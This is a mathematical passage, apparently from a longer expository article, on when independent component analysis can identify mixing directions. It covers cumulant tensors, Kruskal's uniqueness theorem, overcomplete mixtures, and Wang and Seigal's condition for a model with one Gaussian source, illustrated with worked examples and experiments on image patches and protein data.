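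If a source does contain a Gaussian part, its direction is still identifiable, but we cannot tell how the Gaussian variance is divided between the source and the noise. The variance and kurtosis of the source are therefore not identifiable. Setting each source's variance to 1 no longer fixes the length of its column either. In the coin example, the column is 1 in one description and √2 in the other. Forré also proves that every variable splits into a Gaussian-free part and a Gaussian part in only one way, apart from a shift. The model therefore becomes unique again if we assign all Gaussian variance to the noise by convention. Any Gaussian fluctuations in a hidden signal then count as noise, so we still cannot tell where the variance came from.

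Knowing a source's distribution is also not enough to determine its values. Koldovský and Tichavský (2016) argue that estimating the mixing matrix should not be the main goal in the noisy case. They propose judging ICA algorithms against the separation that would minimize mean squared error if the mixing were known.

### Finding only the non-Gaussian subspace

*Non-Gaussian component analysis* has a weaker goal than ICA. It assumes that the data are non-Gaussian inside some unknown subspace E and are independent Gaussian noise in the perpendicular directions, and the task is to find E. The variables inside E may depend on each other in any way, so, as Risk and colleagues point out, the individual components within E are no longer identifiable.

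If the noise is much weaker than the signal, PCA finds E, as *Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2017) notes. The problem is harder when the signal is weaker than the noise, because variance does not identify E. In *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Log-Density Gradient Estimation*, Sasaki, Niu and Sugiyama (2016) estimate the gradient of the log-density and obtain E from a single eigenvalue decomposition. According to *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis using Entropy Methods* (2018), recovering all of E requires an assumption about each direction in it, and it is not enough for the distribution on E as a whole to be far from Gaussian.

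The task can be hard even when E is a single direction. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) considers a direction along which the first m − 1 moments match those of a Gaussian. Under mild further conditions, sum-of-squares methods, a broad family of algorithms, fail with fewer than about d^(m/2) samples. If the first five moments match, this threshold is about d³.

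### Sparse mixing as a substitute for non-Gaussianity

If all the sources are Gaussian, the data contain no information about A beyond the covariance C = AAᵀ, which determines A only up to a rotation. Determining the rotation requires an assumption about A, such as that most of its entries are zero, meaning each source reaches only a few measurements. This is different from assuming sparse sources, which are zero most of the time but may reach every measurement. Rotating a sparse matrix usually fills in its zeros, so the sparsest matrix that fits C may be the true one.

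Choosing the sparsest mixing matrix that fits the covariance does not always recover the true one. Suppose a₁ = (1, 1) and a₂ = (0, 1). The directions (0.71, 1.41) and (0.71, 0) give the same covariance and also have three non-zero entries. The method does succeed with three measurements and directions (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every pair of measurements is correlated, so a matrix with at most five non-zero entries can fit only if one source reaches all three measurements and the other two sources reach one each. The covariance also satisfies c₁₁c₂₃ = c₁₂c₁₃, so the first measurement contains only the shared source. No other matrix with five or fewer non-zero entries fits, apart from changes of order and sign.

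*On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (Ng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives general conditions for the complete case. A source's *support* is the set of measurements it affects.

- *Structural variability:* the supports of any two sources differ in more than one measurement. In the failed example they differ in exactly one.
- *Triangular form:* reordering the rows and columns can make A lower triangular, with only zeros above the diagonal. This excludes, for example, three sources that each reach a different two of three measurements.
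- *Faithfulness:* any equation that the entries of C satisfy comes from the pattern of zeros in A and not from a numerical coincidence. If the non-zero entries are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, this holds with probability 1.

Under these conditions, the sparsest matrix of triangular form that fits C equals A up to the order and signs of its columns. Structural variability is also necessary for any method that relies only on covariance and sparsity. Earlier conditions, from *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), were stricter. They did not allow one source's support to contain another's and would exclude the successful example above.

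The conditions are still demanding. In a triangular matrix, the last source affects only the last measurement. The second-to-last source can affect at most the last two, and structural variability prevents it from affecting both. So at least two sources must each affect only one measurement. Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates, so combining the measurements linearly can destroy it, whereas non-Gaussian sources remain non-Gaussian. The search is harder too, because even though Ng and colleagues replace the count of non-zero entries with a smooth penalty, the optimisation can still stop at a poor local solution, so they run it several times. They do not analyse how many samples the method needs.

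In their simulations with ten sources and 1,000 samples, the covariance method's accuracy stayed roughly constant as the share of Gaussian sources rose from none to all. FastICA, a standard algorithm that maximises non-Gaussianity, got worse as the share rose, though it could still do well with a few Gaussian sources. These tests used data built to satisfy the conditions, and the covariance method did much worse when the supports violated them.

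Abrahamsen and Rigollet (2018), in *Sparse Gaussian ICA*, had instead taken A to be random. Each entry is non-zero with probability θ, independently of the others, and non-zero entries are Gaussian. Their theorem requires θ to lie, up to constants, between (log d)/d and 1/√k. The upper limit ensures that measurements share few sources. Two measurements share kθ² sources on average, so if θ is well below 1/√k, most pairs share none and most of the remaining pairs share exactly one.

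Their algorithm picks two measurements with non-zero covariance and assumes that they share only source j. The two corresponding rows of C are then proportional in most of the columns for measurements that source j affects. The most common ratio between the rows therefore reveals a large part of the support of aⱼ, and further ratios fill in its entries. The algorithm checks the result, subtracts aⱼaⱼᵀ from C and starts again.

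This works even when there are more sources than measurements. The sources need only be uncorrelated, and each measurement can contain independent noise. About k² samples are enough, and sparser matrices need fewer. But the guarantee holds only with high probability over random matrices, and nearly all pairs of measurements must be uncorrelated, which an analyst can check in the covariance matrix.

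## How do higher-order cumulants reveal the mixing directions?

For non-Gaussian sources, the cumulants above order two contain the information missing from the covariance. Excess kurtosis measures one of these cumulants along a single direction. A *cumulant tensor* holds the cumulants of a given order for all directions, and its entries have a simple relation to the mixing directions.

A tensor of order r is an array of numbers with r indices, so a vector has order one and a matrix has order two. The order-r cumulant tensor of x has one entry for every choice of r measurements, with repetition allowed. That entry is their *joint cumulant*. For variables with mean zero, the joint cumulants of orders two and three are the averages E[XY] and E[XYZ]. At order four, the joint cumulant is

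cum(W, X, Y, Z) = E[WXYZ] − E[WX]E[YZ] − E[WY]E[XZ] − E[WZ]E[XY].

If all four variables are the same, this is the fourth cumulant of that variable. The order of the variables doesn't matter, so the tensor is *symmetric*.

Comon and De Lathauwer (2009), in *Handbook of Blind Source Separation, Independent Component Analysis and Applications*, derive the structure of this tensor from two properties. A joint cumulant is linear in each of its variables and is zero if the variables split into two groups that are independent of each other. For example, if s₁ and s₂ are independent with variance 1, the average of s₁²s₂² is 1, but cum(s₁, s₁, s₂, s₂) = 1 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 0. So a joint cumulant of the sources can be non-zero only when all r variables are the same source.

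Each measurement is a weighted sum of sources. When we expand a joint cumulant of measurements by linearity, every term that mixes different sources disappears, which leaves one term per source. For example,

cum(x₁, x₁, x₂, x₂) = κ₄(s₁)a₁₁²a₂₁² + … + κ₄(sₖ)a₁ₖ²a₂ₖ².

Write a^⊗r for the r-fold outer product of a vector a with itself, the tensor whose entries are all the products of r entries of a. Then the whole order-r cumulant tensor is

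κᵣ(x) = κᵣ(s₁)a₁^⊗r + κᵣ(s₂)a₂^⊗r + … + κᵣ(sₖ)aₖ^⊗r.

Each source contributes one term, which contains its mixing direction and its order-r cumulant. The formula requires only that the sources are independent and have finite moments up to order r. At order two, a^⊗2 is the matrix aaᵀ, and the formula gives the covariance. Above order two, the formula also holds for data with Gaussian noise, x = As + e, because the noise adds nothing to the higher cumulants, even if it is correlated across measurements. A method that works directly on a higher-order cumulant tensor therefore avoids the errors that noise causes in whitening.

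The tensor can also be written as a polynomial. For any vector t, the order-r cumulant of the projection tᵀx is

κᵣ(s₁)(a₁ᵀt)ʳ + … + κᵣ(sₖ)(aₖᵀt)ʳ.

Finding the mixing directions from the tensor thus means writing a known polynomial as a weighted sum of r-th powers of linear expressions.

### Why tensors split in fewer ways than matrices

Let p = a₁ᵀt and q = a₂ᵀt, and suppose two sources have variance 1. The polynomial for the covariance is p² + q², and

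p² + q² = ((p + q)/√2)² + ((p − q)/√2)².

This is the cat+car ambiguity again. At order four the same substitution gives

((p + q)/√2)⁴ + ((p − q)/√2)⁴ = ½p⁴ + 3p²q² + ½q⁴,

which is not p⁴ + q⁴. The cross terms cancel for squares but not for fourth powers.

A tensor has *rank one* if it is the outer product of r vectors, and the *rank* of any tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it. A sum with this smallest number of terms is called a *canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition*. De Lathauwer and Castaing (2006), in *Second-Order Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures*, note that, unlike a decomposition of a matrix into rank-one terms, a CP decomposition can be unique even if its terms are not perpendicular and outnumber the dimensions. Unique here means up to order and scale, as in ICA.

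Every term in a cumulant tensor repeats one vector r times. The *symmetric rank* is the smallest number of terms in a decomposition where every term has this form. It equals the ordinary rank for matrices, and Comon asked whether the same holds for symmetric tensors of higher order. It does not always hold. *A 27 x 27 x 27 counterexample to Comon's conjecture* (Lovitz, 2026) gives a third-order tensor with rank 55 and symmetric rank 56, found with the help of the language model GPT-6 Astra. Earlier explicit counterexamples had order four or more and at least 190 dimensions. For ICA we want the symmetric decomposition, which is the same as the ordinary one wherever the next theorem applies.

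### Kruskal's theorem

The *Kruskal rank* K of the mixing matrix is the largest number such that every set of K columns is linearly independent. It can be smaller than the ordinary rank, which requires only one independent set of that size. For example, if the columns are the four coordinate axes in four dimensions and (1, 1, 1, 0), the ordinary rank is 4 but K is 3, because the fifth column is the sum of the first three. If no two columns are parallel, K is at least 2. If there are at least d columns and their entries are drawn from a continuous distribution, K equals d with probability 1.

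Joseph Kruskal proved his uniqueness theorem for third-order tensors in 1977, and others later extended it to higher orders. For a symmetric tensor with k terms, all with non-zero weights, the condition is

rK ≥ 2k + r − 1.

If the condition holds, the tensor has rank k and no other decomposition into k terms, symmetric or not. When K = d, the condition allows k up to about 1.5d at order three and 2d at order four, so a single cumulant tensor can determine more directions than there are measurements.

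The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the five directions above, it fails at order four, where it requires 12 ≥ 13, although a different test below shows that the decomposition is unique. It holds at order five, where it requires 15 ≥ 14. The condition can also be slow to check, since K depends on every subset of columns. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2016), in *Effective criteria for specific identifiability of tensors and forms*, estimate that testing every set of ten among 90 directions in ten dimensions would take about six days at ten billion operations per second.

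At higher orders, grouping the indices lets Kruskal's theorem cover more directions. For example, a^⊗6 can be written as the third-order term (a^⊗2)⊗(a^⊗2)⊗(a^⊗2). In four dimensions, the vectors a^⊗2 span a ten-dimensional space, so more of them can be linearly independent. Kruskal's condition then allows up to 14 directions, compared with at most nine when it is applied directly at order six. Chiantini and colleagues confirmed this on an example with 14 random directions. At order four, grouping does not raise the limit for generic directions.

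The theorem also applies to tensors that do not come from higher cumulants. If the samples form a time series, one can stack the covariances at different time lags into a third-order tensor. De Lathauwer and Castaing did this with four channels and five or six filtered Gaussian sources, and recovered the mixing matrix to about two digits from 5,000 samples. The method requires sources that fluctuate differently over time, so it does not help with samples that have no meaningful order.

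### Three sources and two measurements

The smallest overcomplete case has d = 2 and k = 3. A symmetric fourth-order tensor in two dimensions has five distinct entries, because each entry depends only on how many of its four indices refer to the first measurement. The unknowns are three angles and three weights. With five equations for six unknowns, we should expect a continuous family of solutions. A sixth-order tensor has seven distinct entries for the same six unknowns.

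To see what goes wrong at order four, take three Laplace sources of variance 1, each with fourth cumulant 3, and let the mixing directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Apart from the common factor 3, the five entries are 2, 1, 1, 1, 2. James Joseph Sylvester found a way to solve such problems in 1851, and Reznick (2010), in *On the length of binary forms*, gives an elementary proof. Instead of looking for the directions (α, β) one by one, we look for a cubic

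h(α, β) = c₀α³ + c₁α²β + c₂αβ² + c₃β³

that is zero at all three of them. Sylvester's theorem turns this into linear equations whose coefficients are consecutive entries of the tensor:

2c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 0
c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ = 0.

The true directions correspond to (c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃) = (0, 1, −1, 0), which gives h = αβ(α − β). But two equations leave a whole family of cubics. Another member is (2, −3, −3, 2), which is zero at (1, −1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). We can check this solution directly, because

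p⁴ + q⁴ + (p + q)⁴ = [(p − q)⁴ + (2p + q)⁴ + (p + 2q)⁴]/9.

If we divide the new directions by √3, the same three Laplace sources give the same fourth-order tensor and the same covariance matrix, which has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it. All odd cumulants are zero because the sources are symmetric, so the two mixtures agree in every cumulant up to order five.

After whitening, the three mixing directions are 120 degrees apart and the excess kurtosis is 1.5 in every direction of the plane, so maximising kurtosis cannot find the mixing directions. Rotating all three together leaves the fourth-order cumulants unchanged, which gives rise to the family of solutions. The sixth cumulant, however, varies with direction, from 7.5 midway between neighbouring mixing lines to about 9.2 along them.

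At order six, the entries are proportional to 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, and Sylvester's theorem gives four equations, two of them identical. They force c₀ = c₃ = 0 and c₂ = −c₁, so only the true cubic is left. This uniqueness follows from a general result. Reznick shows that any r + 1 powers of order r in two variables are linearly independent if no two of the underlying directions are parallel. Subtracting one decomposition from another gives a linear relation among such powers, so two different decompositions must have at least r + 2 terms between them. Two three-term decompositions have six terms in total, which meets this bound at order four but not at order five or six.

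Kruskal's condition gives the same answer. With K = 2, it becomes r ≥ 2k − 1, so three sources require order five, or order six if they are symmetric, because the fifth-order tensor is then zero. For the pentagon of features in a plane, the condition requires order nine, or ten if the sources are symmetric. If the five symmetric sources also have the same distribution, rotating the regular pentagon leaves every cumulant up to order nine unchanged.

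### How many directions can one tensor determine?

Two dimensions are unusually restrictive. A symmetric tensor of order r in d dimensions has C(d + r − 1, r) distinct entries, where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from m. A decomposition into k terms has kd unknowns, since each term has d − 1 for its direction and one for its weight. The decomposition can therefore be unique only if kd is at most the number of distinct entries.

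Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015), in *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank*, proved that this simple count is nearly the whole story. If r is at least three and

k < C(d + r − 1, r)/d,

then a generic symmetric tensor with k terms has a unique decomposition, with three exceptions:

| Order r | Dimensions d | Terms k |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
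| 6 | 3 | 9 |

In each exception there are exactly two decompositions over the complex numbers. If we treat directions as points in projective space, the directions from both decompositions lie on a single elliptic curve. Ballico and others had already settled orders four and above, and the 2015 paper completed the proof for order three. The same three mathematicians noted in 2016 that the theorem also holds for real tensors, but they did not know how often the second decomposition in the exceptional cases is real.

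The bound is far above Kruskal's. Between the two is a test by Anthony Iarrobino and Vassil Kanev, which writes the fourth-order tensor as a matrix M with a row and a column for each pair of measurements:

M = κ₄(s₁)v₁v₁ᵀ + … + κ₄(sₖ)vₖvₖᵀ,

where vⱼ lists all products of two entries of aⱼ. If the vⱼ are linearly independent and the weights are non-zero, the vectors that M sends to zero are the coefficients of the quadratic equations that all the mixing directions satisfy. A rival decomposition with k terms would produce the same M, so its directions would satisfy the same equations. If the equations have no other solutions, there is no rival.

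With a direction written as (p, q, u, v), the equations for the five directions that failed Kruskal's condition are pv = qv = uv = 0 and pq = pu = qu. Up to scale, the only solutions are the five directions themselves. For generic directions, the test succeeds up to k = d(d − 1)/2. *Overcomplete Order-3 Tensor Decomposition, Blind Deconvolution, and Gaussian Mixture Models* (Chen and Rademacher, 2022) points out that third-order tensors have no equally useful matrix form, which is one reason they are harder to decompose in the overcomplete case.

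At order four, the three limits on k for generic directions are:

| Dimensions d | Kruskal's condition | Quadratic equations | Generic uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 45 | 71 |
| 768 | 1,534 | 294,528 | 19,022,176 |

The second row uses the width of the activations in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The fourth-order cumulants of these activations could determine about twice as many directions as dimensions under Kruskal's condition, and about 25,000 times as many directions as dimensions under the generic theorem. They could therefore determine the directions of millions of features, provided that the features are independent and their directions are generic.

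The second proviso is serious. If three mixing directions lie in one plane, such as a₁, a₂ and a₁ + a₂, and their sources have equal fourth cumulants, we can replace them with multiples of a₁ − a₂, 2a₁ + a₂ and a₁ + 2a₂ without changing the fourth-order tensor. This follows because the identity for three fourth powers holds for any p and q, and it is true even with only three sources in 768 dimensions. The directions also can't be identified when the cumulants are unequal and non-zero, because Sylvester's equations still leave a family of cubics. A random matrix with d ≥ 3 has probability zero of containing such a triple, but the directions a network learns are not random. If a network had one feature for cats, one for cars and a third, independent feature along cat+car, we could not identify the three directions from its fourth-order cumulants alone.

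These limits apply to a tensor of a single order, and they rise with the order. In ten dimensions, the generic bound allows 21 directions at order three, 71 at order four and 500 at order six. By the Kagan–Linnik–Rao theorem, the full distribution has no such limit when the sources are non-Gaussian and their directions are distinct. The limits also assume that the tensor is known exactly, but at d = 768 the fourth-order tensor has about 14.6 billion distinct entries. Comon and De Lathauwer note that the number of samples, the noise and the closeness of the directions limit k further in practice.

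### Sources that are missing from a tensor

A source whose order-r cumulant is zero contributes nothing to the order-r tensor, so no decomposition of that tensor can reveal its direction. This is true of Gaussian sources at every order above two and of symmetric sources at every odd order. A source s is symmetric if s and −s have the same distribution, and therefore the same cumulants. Because flipping the sign of a variable also flips the sign of its odd cumulants, the odd cumulants of a symmetric source must be zero.

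The table gives the cumulants of several sources, all scaled to variance 1:

| Source | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin, +1 or −1 | 0 | −2 | 16 |
| Laplace | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Three-valued, p = 1/6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| On/off, on about 21% of the time | 1.41 | 0 | −24 |
| Exponential | 2 | 6 | 120 |

The three-valued source, which the kurtosis method could not recover, has a nonzero sixth-order cumulant. Because the same mixing directions occur at every order, an analyst can take some directions from one tensor and the rest from another. When exactly one source is Gaussian, Wang and Seigal decompose the fourth-order tensor to find the directions of the non-Gaussian sources, then use the covariance to look for the Gaussian source's direction.

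A weak source can also be nearly missing from the cumulant, because the weight of its term depends on the source's amplitude as well as the shape of its distribution. Halving the amplitude divides the term by 8 at order three, 16 at order four and 64 at order six. Using a higher order allows more directions to be identified, but it also makes weak sources harder to detect next to strong ones.

Unlike even orders, odd orders can help determine the sign of a direction. At order four, a and −a give the same term. At order three, replacing a with −a changes the sign of the term's weight. Suppose we know that a feature is usually zero and takes positive values of about the same strength on a small fraction of inputs. Its third cumulant is then positive, so if we choose the sign of a that makes the weight positive, a will point towards the presence of the feature.

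## When can more sources than measurements be identified?

*Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2004) extended Comon's theorem to mixing matrices of any shape. It proved that if no source is Gaussian, the mixing matrix A is identifiable exactly when no two of its columns are parallel. Two measurements are therefore enough to determine the mixing directions of any number of non-Gaussian sources, as long as those directions are all different.

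The condition is necessary because we can merge two sources with parallel columns into one. It is sufficient by the Kagan–Linnik–Rao theorem: every column of A is parallel to some column of any alternative matrix B. If B has no more columns than A, it therefore has no other columns. Without a limit on the number of columns, B could have extra columns for Gaussian parts split off from several sources.

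The limits on cumulant tensors do not contradict this theorem, because each limit applies to a single order. Suppose that As and Br have the same distribution, that A and B have k columns each, and that the sources have finite moments of all orders. Suppose also that some column b of B is parallel to no column of A. The two matrices contain at most 2k − 1 other directions, and for each of these we can choose a vector that is perpendicular to it but not to b. Multiplying the cumulant tensor of order 2k − 1 by these vectors, one for each index, removes every term except b's. The same calculation with As gives zero, so the order-(2k − 1) cumulant of b's source must be zero. The argument also works at every higher order, and by Marcinkiewicz's theorem a variable whose cumulants are all zero from some order on is Gaussian. The order needed can therefore grow with the number of sources, as it did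 for the pentagon.

Even when A is identifiable, the distributions of the sources may not be. Eriksson and Koivunen, in *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, give an example that also works with real numbers. Let the mixing directions be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let the data be

x₁ = y₁ + y₃ + y₄ + g₁ + g₂
x₂ = y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + g₁ − g₂,

where g₁ and g₂ are Gaussian with variance 1, the y's are non-Gaussian, and all six variables are independent. The four sources could be y₁, y₂, y₃ + g₁ and y₄ + g₂. They could equally be y₁ + g₁ + g₂, y₂ + g₁ − g₂, y₃ and y₄, which are also independent. The mixing matrix is the same in both cases, but the Gaussian noise has moved from the last two sources to the first two. It can do so because

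a₃a₃ᵀ + a₄a₄ᵀ = 2a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ.

### One Gaussian source

In the complete case, a single Gaussian source does not prevent identification. Eriksson and Koivunen found an example with three sources and two measurements in which it does, so their conditions exclude Gaussian sources whenever k > d. This is stricter than necessary, because many overcomplete matrices remain identifiable with one Gaussian source.

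Wang and Seigal found the exact condition. They call A identifiable if the data determine it for every choice of independent, non-constant sources of which at most one is Gaussian. (With two or more Gaussian sources, the data never determine A.) If no two columns of A are parallel, then A is identifiable exactly when the following holds:

- No linear combination of a₁a₁ᵀ, …, aₖaₖᵀ equals bbᵀ for a real vector b ≠ 0, unless b is parallel to a column of A.

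Comon's theorem is a special case. If A is invertible, we can change coordinates so that its columns are the axes. The linear combinations are then the diagonal matrices, and a diagonal matrix of the form bbᵀ has only one non-zero entry, so b lies along an axis.

To see why the condition is sufficient, let sₖ be the Gaussian source, with variance 1. A rival description Br also has one Gaussian source and at most k columns. By the Kagan–Linnik–Rao theorem, the columns of the non-Gaussian sources agree up to order and scale, so we can write them identically in both descriptions. Only the last column can differ. Call it b, and give its source variance 1 as well. If the variances are finite, equating the two covariance matrices gives

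bbᵀ = aₖaₖᵀ + λ₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + λₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁ᵀ,

where λⱼ is the variance of sⱼ minus the variance of rⱼ. The condition now forces b to be parallel to a column of A. That column must be aₖ, because otherwise B would have two parallel columns. If some variances are infinite, Wang and Seigal compare the logarithms of the characteristic functions instead. They show that the logarithms for sⱼ and rⱼ differ by a polynomial near zero, and the quadratic terms give the same equation.

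Conversely, if such an equation holds for some b that is not parallel to any column, we can build two descriptions of the same data. In both, we start with any independent non-Gaussian variables y₁, …, yₖ₋₁ as the first k − 1 sources and use a standard Gaussian as the last. For each positive λⱼ, we add independent Gaussian noise of variance λⱼ to source j of the first description, and for each negative λⱼ, we add independent Gaussian noise of variance |λⱼ| to source j of the second. The Gaussian parts of the two descriptions now have the same covariance, so As and Br have the same distribution.

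The condition involves no higher powers of the columns, which Wang and Seigal acknowledge may be surprising. A Gaussian source affects only the covariance, and the rest of the distribution already determines all the other columns, so higher-order cumulants contain no direct information about the one remaining column.

### A two-by-three counterexample

Let the mixing directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the third belongs to the Gaussian source. This matrix fails the condition, because for b = (1, 2)

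bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ.

Both sides are the matrix with 1 and 4 on the diagonal and 2 off it. To turn this into an actual ambiguity, Wang and Seigal take two exponential variables y₁ and y₂ and two standard Gaussians g₁ and g₂, all independent. The data are

x₁ = y₁ + g₁ + g₂
x₂ = y₂ + 2g₂,

and two different sets of sources produce them:

| Source | First description | Second description |
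|---|---|---|
| Along (1, 0) | y₁ | y₁ + g₁ |
| Along (0, 1) | y₂ − g₁ + g₂ | y₂ |
| Gaussian | g₁ + g₂, along (1, 1) | g₂, along (1, 2) |

The sources in the first description are independent because g₂ − g₁ and g₁ + g₂ are independent. The two non-Gaussian sources have the same directions in both descriptions, so only the Gaussian source's column remains undetermined.

The data still constrain that column. The Gaussian part of the data, (g₁ + g₂, 2g₂), has a covariance matrix with 2 and 4 on the diagonal and 2 off it. A Gaussian source of variance 1 along b must account for the whole off-diagonal entry, so b₁b₂ = 2. The other two sources contribute the rest of the diagonal, which cannot be negative, so b₁² ≤ 2 and b₂² ≤ 4. The slope b₂/b₁ is therefore between 1 and 2, so the Gaussian source can lie only along (1, 1), (1, 2) or a direction between them.

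If the two non-Gaussian sources were exponential with no Gaussian part, this range would shrink to a single direction. With data y₁a₁ + y₂a₂ + g₁a₃, the conditions become b₁b₂ = 1, b₁² ≤ 1 and b₂² ≤ 1, which only ±(1, 1) satisfies. So a matrix that is not identifiable in Wang and Seigal's sense has an ambiguous last column for some sources, but may not for others. Their general construction requires at least one non-Gaussian source with a Gaussian part. If no λⱼ were positive, aₖaₖᵀ would be the sum of bbᵀ and other matrices of the same kind with positive weights, which is possible only if b is parallel to aₖ.

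### How many sources are too many?

With two measurements and three sources, every matrix fails the condition, because three matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ from different directions span all the symmetric 2-by-2 matrices. Larger matrices leave more room. One of Wang and Seigal's examples has four measurements and six sources, with the four axes, (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1) as directions. They checked it by computer algebra, but it is also easy to check by hand. The axes contribute only to the diagonal, so if the last two directions have weights λ₅ and λ₆, the off-diagonal entries of bbᵀ must satisfy

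b₁b₂ = b₁b₃ = λ₅, b₂b₄ = b₃b₄ = λ₆, b₂b₃ = λ₅ + λ₆, b₁b₄ = 0.

If b₁ = 0, then λ₅ = 0 and the products b₂b₃, b₂b₄ and b₃b₄ are all equal, so b is parallel to (0, 1, 1, 1) or to an axis. If b₄ = 0, then b is parallel to (1, 1, 1, 0) or to an axis, by the same reasoning. Therefore the matrix is identifiable whichever of the six sources is Gaussian.

A generic matrix with four rows can have at most six columns and still be identifiable. For d rows, the limit is about d(d − 1)/2, which we can find by counting equations. A matrix bbᵀ is a linear combination of the aⱼaⱼᵀ exactly when b satisfies every homogeneous quadratic equation that all the columns of A satisfy. For k generic columns, there are d(d + 1)/2 − k independent such equations, as long as this number is positive. Up to scale, b has d − 1 unknowns. When k ≤ d(d − 1)/2, there are more equations than unknowns, and Wang and Seigal prove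 that the columns of a generic A are then the only solutions.

With one more column, there are as many equations as unknowns, and the equations have exactly 2^(d−1) solutions over the complex numbers. The columns of A account for k of these. Only real solutions matter for ICA, and non-real solutions come in conjugate pairs. If the number of remaining solutions is odd, at least one of them is real, so A is not identifiable. If it is even, they may all be non-real.

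| d | k = d(d − 1)/2 + 1 | Complex solutions | Solutions left over | Is a generic A identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 | No |
| 5 | 11 | 16 | 5 | No |
| 6 | 16 | 32 | 16 | Sometimes |
| 7 | 22 | 64 | 42 | Sometimes |
| 8 | 29 | 128 | 99 | No |

For d ≥ 4, a generic matrix with d(d − 1)/2 + 1 columns is not identifiable if d leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4. If the remainder is 2 or 3, a random matrix of this size is identifiable with probability strictly between 0 and 1. Wang and Seigal leave the values of these probabilities as an open problem. With d(d − 1)/2 + 2 or more columns, the equations have infinitely many complex solutions, and for a generic matrix, at least one real solution is not a column of the matrix.

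These are the same quadratic equations as in Iarrobino and Kanev's test for fourth-order tensors, so they give the same limit of 294,528 columns at d = 768.

Matrices with special structure can be identifiable above the generic limit or non-identifiable within it. Wang and Seigal give an identifiable matrix with four rows and eight columns, two more than the generic limit. They also note that three columns in one plane make a matrix non-identifiable in any number of dimensions, for the same reason as in the two-by-three example. An identifiable matrix can also be very close to a non-identifiable one. For example, the matrix with columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, t) is identifiable for every nonzero t, however small, but not for t = 0.

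No known algorithm can check the condition for a given matrix in polynomial time. Wang and Seigal report that solving the equations symbolically takes time doubly exponential in d in the worst case, while the standard numerical method takes at least on the order of 2^d steps. They therefore offer the generic count as a rule of thumb for matrices without special structure.

### Recovering the matrix from two cumulants

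The proof also suggests an algorithm for the case where exactly one source is Gaussian. It has two steps:

1. Decompose the fourth-order cumulant tensor to find the k − 1 non-Gaussian columns.
2. Find the vector v and weights l₁, …, lₖ that make l₁a₁a₁ᵀ + … + lₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁ᵀ + lₖvvᵀ as close as possible to the covariance matrix. The vector v is the estimate of the Gaussian column.

The exact second- and fourth-order cumulants determine a generic A when k ≤ d(d − 1)/2 and the non-Gaussian sources have non-zero fourth cumulants. The limit on k comes from the second step, since fourth-order tensors can determine many more directions. The theorem guarantees a unique answer, but not that the numerical search will find it. The second step searches from a random starting point using Powell's method, which does not need derivatives. For real data and small samples, Wang and Seigal ran the search ten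 times and kept the best fit.

They first tested the algorithm on synthetic matrices with six to nine rows, giving it exact cumulants and running 1,000 experiments for each matrix size. The predicted limits for six, seven, eight and nine rows are 16, 22, 28 and 36 columns. The average error stayed low up to these limits and rose beyond them. With six and seven rows, it had already risen slightly at the limit, where only some matrices are identifiable.

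With six rows, Wang and Seigal also varied the variance of the Gaussian source from 0.01 to 100. The error was larger when the variance was small, because a weak source contributes little to the covariance. Raising the number of search iterations to 500,000 made the results less sensitive to the variance, so part of the error came from the search rather than the data. In tests with cumulants estimated from samples of exponential or Student t sources, the error fell as the sample size grew. Wang and Seigal have no theory of how many samples the algorithm needs.

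Their first real dataset was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They converted 50,000 images to greyscale and cut the centre of each into 16 patches of 7 by 7 pixels. This gave 800,000 patches with 49 measurements each, which they split in half. Fitting 114 sources to each half produced two sets of 114 small images that looked alike. The Gaussian columns from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. In both halves, the estimated Gaussian noise was greater at the centre of a patch than at its edges. Since 114 sources is far below the generic limit of 1,176, the theory predicts a unique answer if the model is right. However, estimates from two halves of one dataset can match and still be wrong, and nobody knows the true sources of image patches.

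The second dataset measures 11 proteins in individual cells. Wang and Seigal modelled it with a version of LiNGAM, a method that uses ICA to infer which variables influence which. In their version, each protein's level is a weighted sum of the levels of the proteins that influence it, plus its own non-Gaussian noise and a multiple of one Gaussian source common to all the proteins. Solving these equations for the protein levels gives an ICA model with 11 measurements and 12 sources, below the generic limit of 55 sources.

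Wang and Seigal again split the data in half, this time within each of the 13 experimental conditions, and compared the estimated effects of the Gaussian source over 1,000 runs. The estimates from the two halves agreed much better than random matrices would. They take this as validation of the model, but it shows only that the estimate is stable, not that the noise is independent or the influences linear. In 100 repeated runs, praf and pmek most often ranked among the three proteins most affected by the shared noise.

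## Does knowing the mixing matrix give back the sources?

Knowing A gives back the sources in the complete case, but not in general in the overcomplete case. Eriksson and Koivunen therefore distinguish identifiability from two stronger properties of an ICA model:

- *Unique:* the model is identifiable, and matching sources also have the same distributions, up to shift and scale.
- *Separable:* some matrix W turns x into k independent variables, and every such W returns the sources themselves, up to order and scale.

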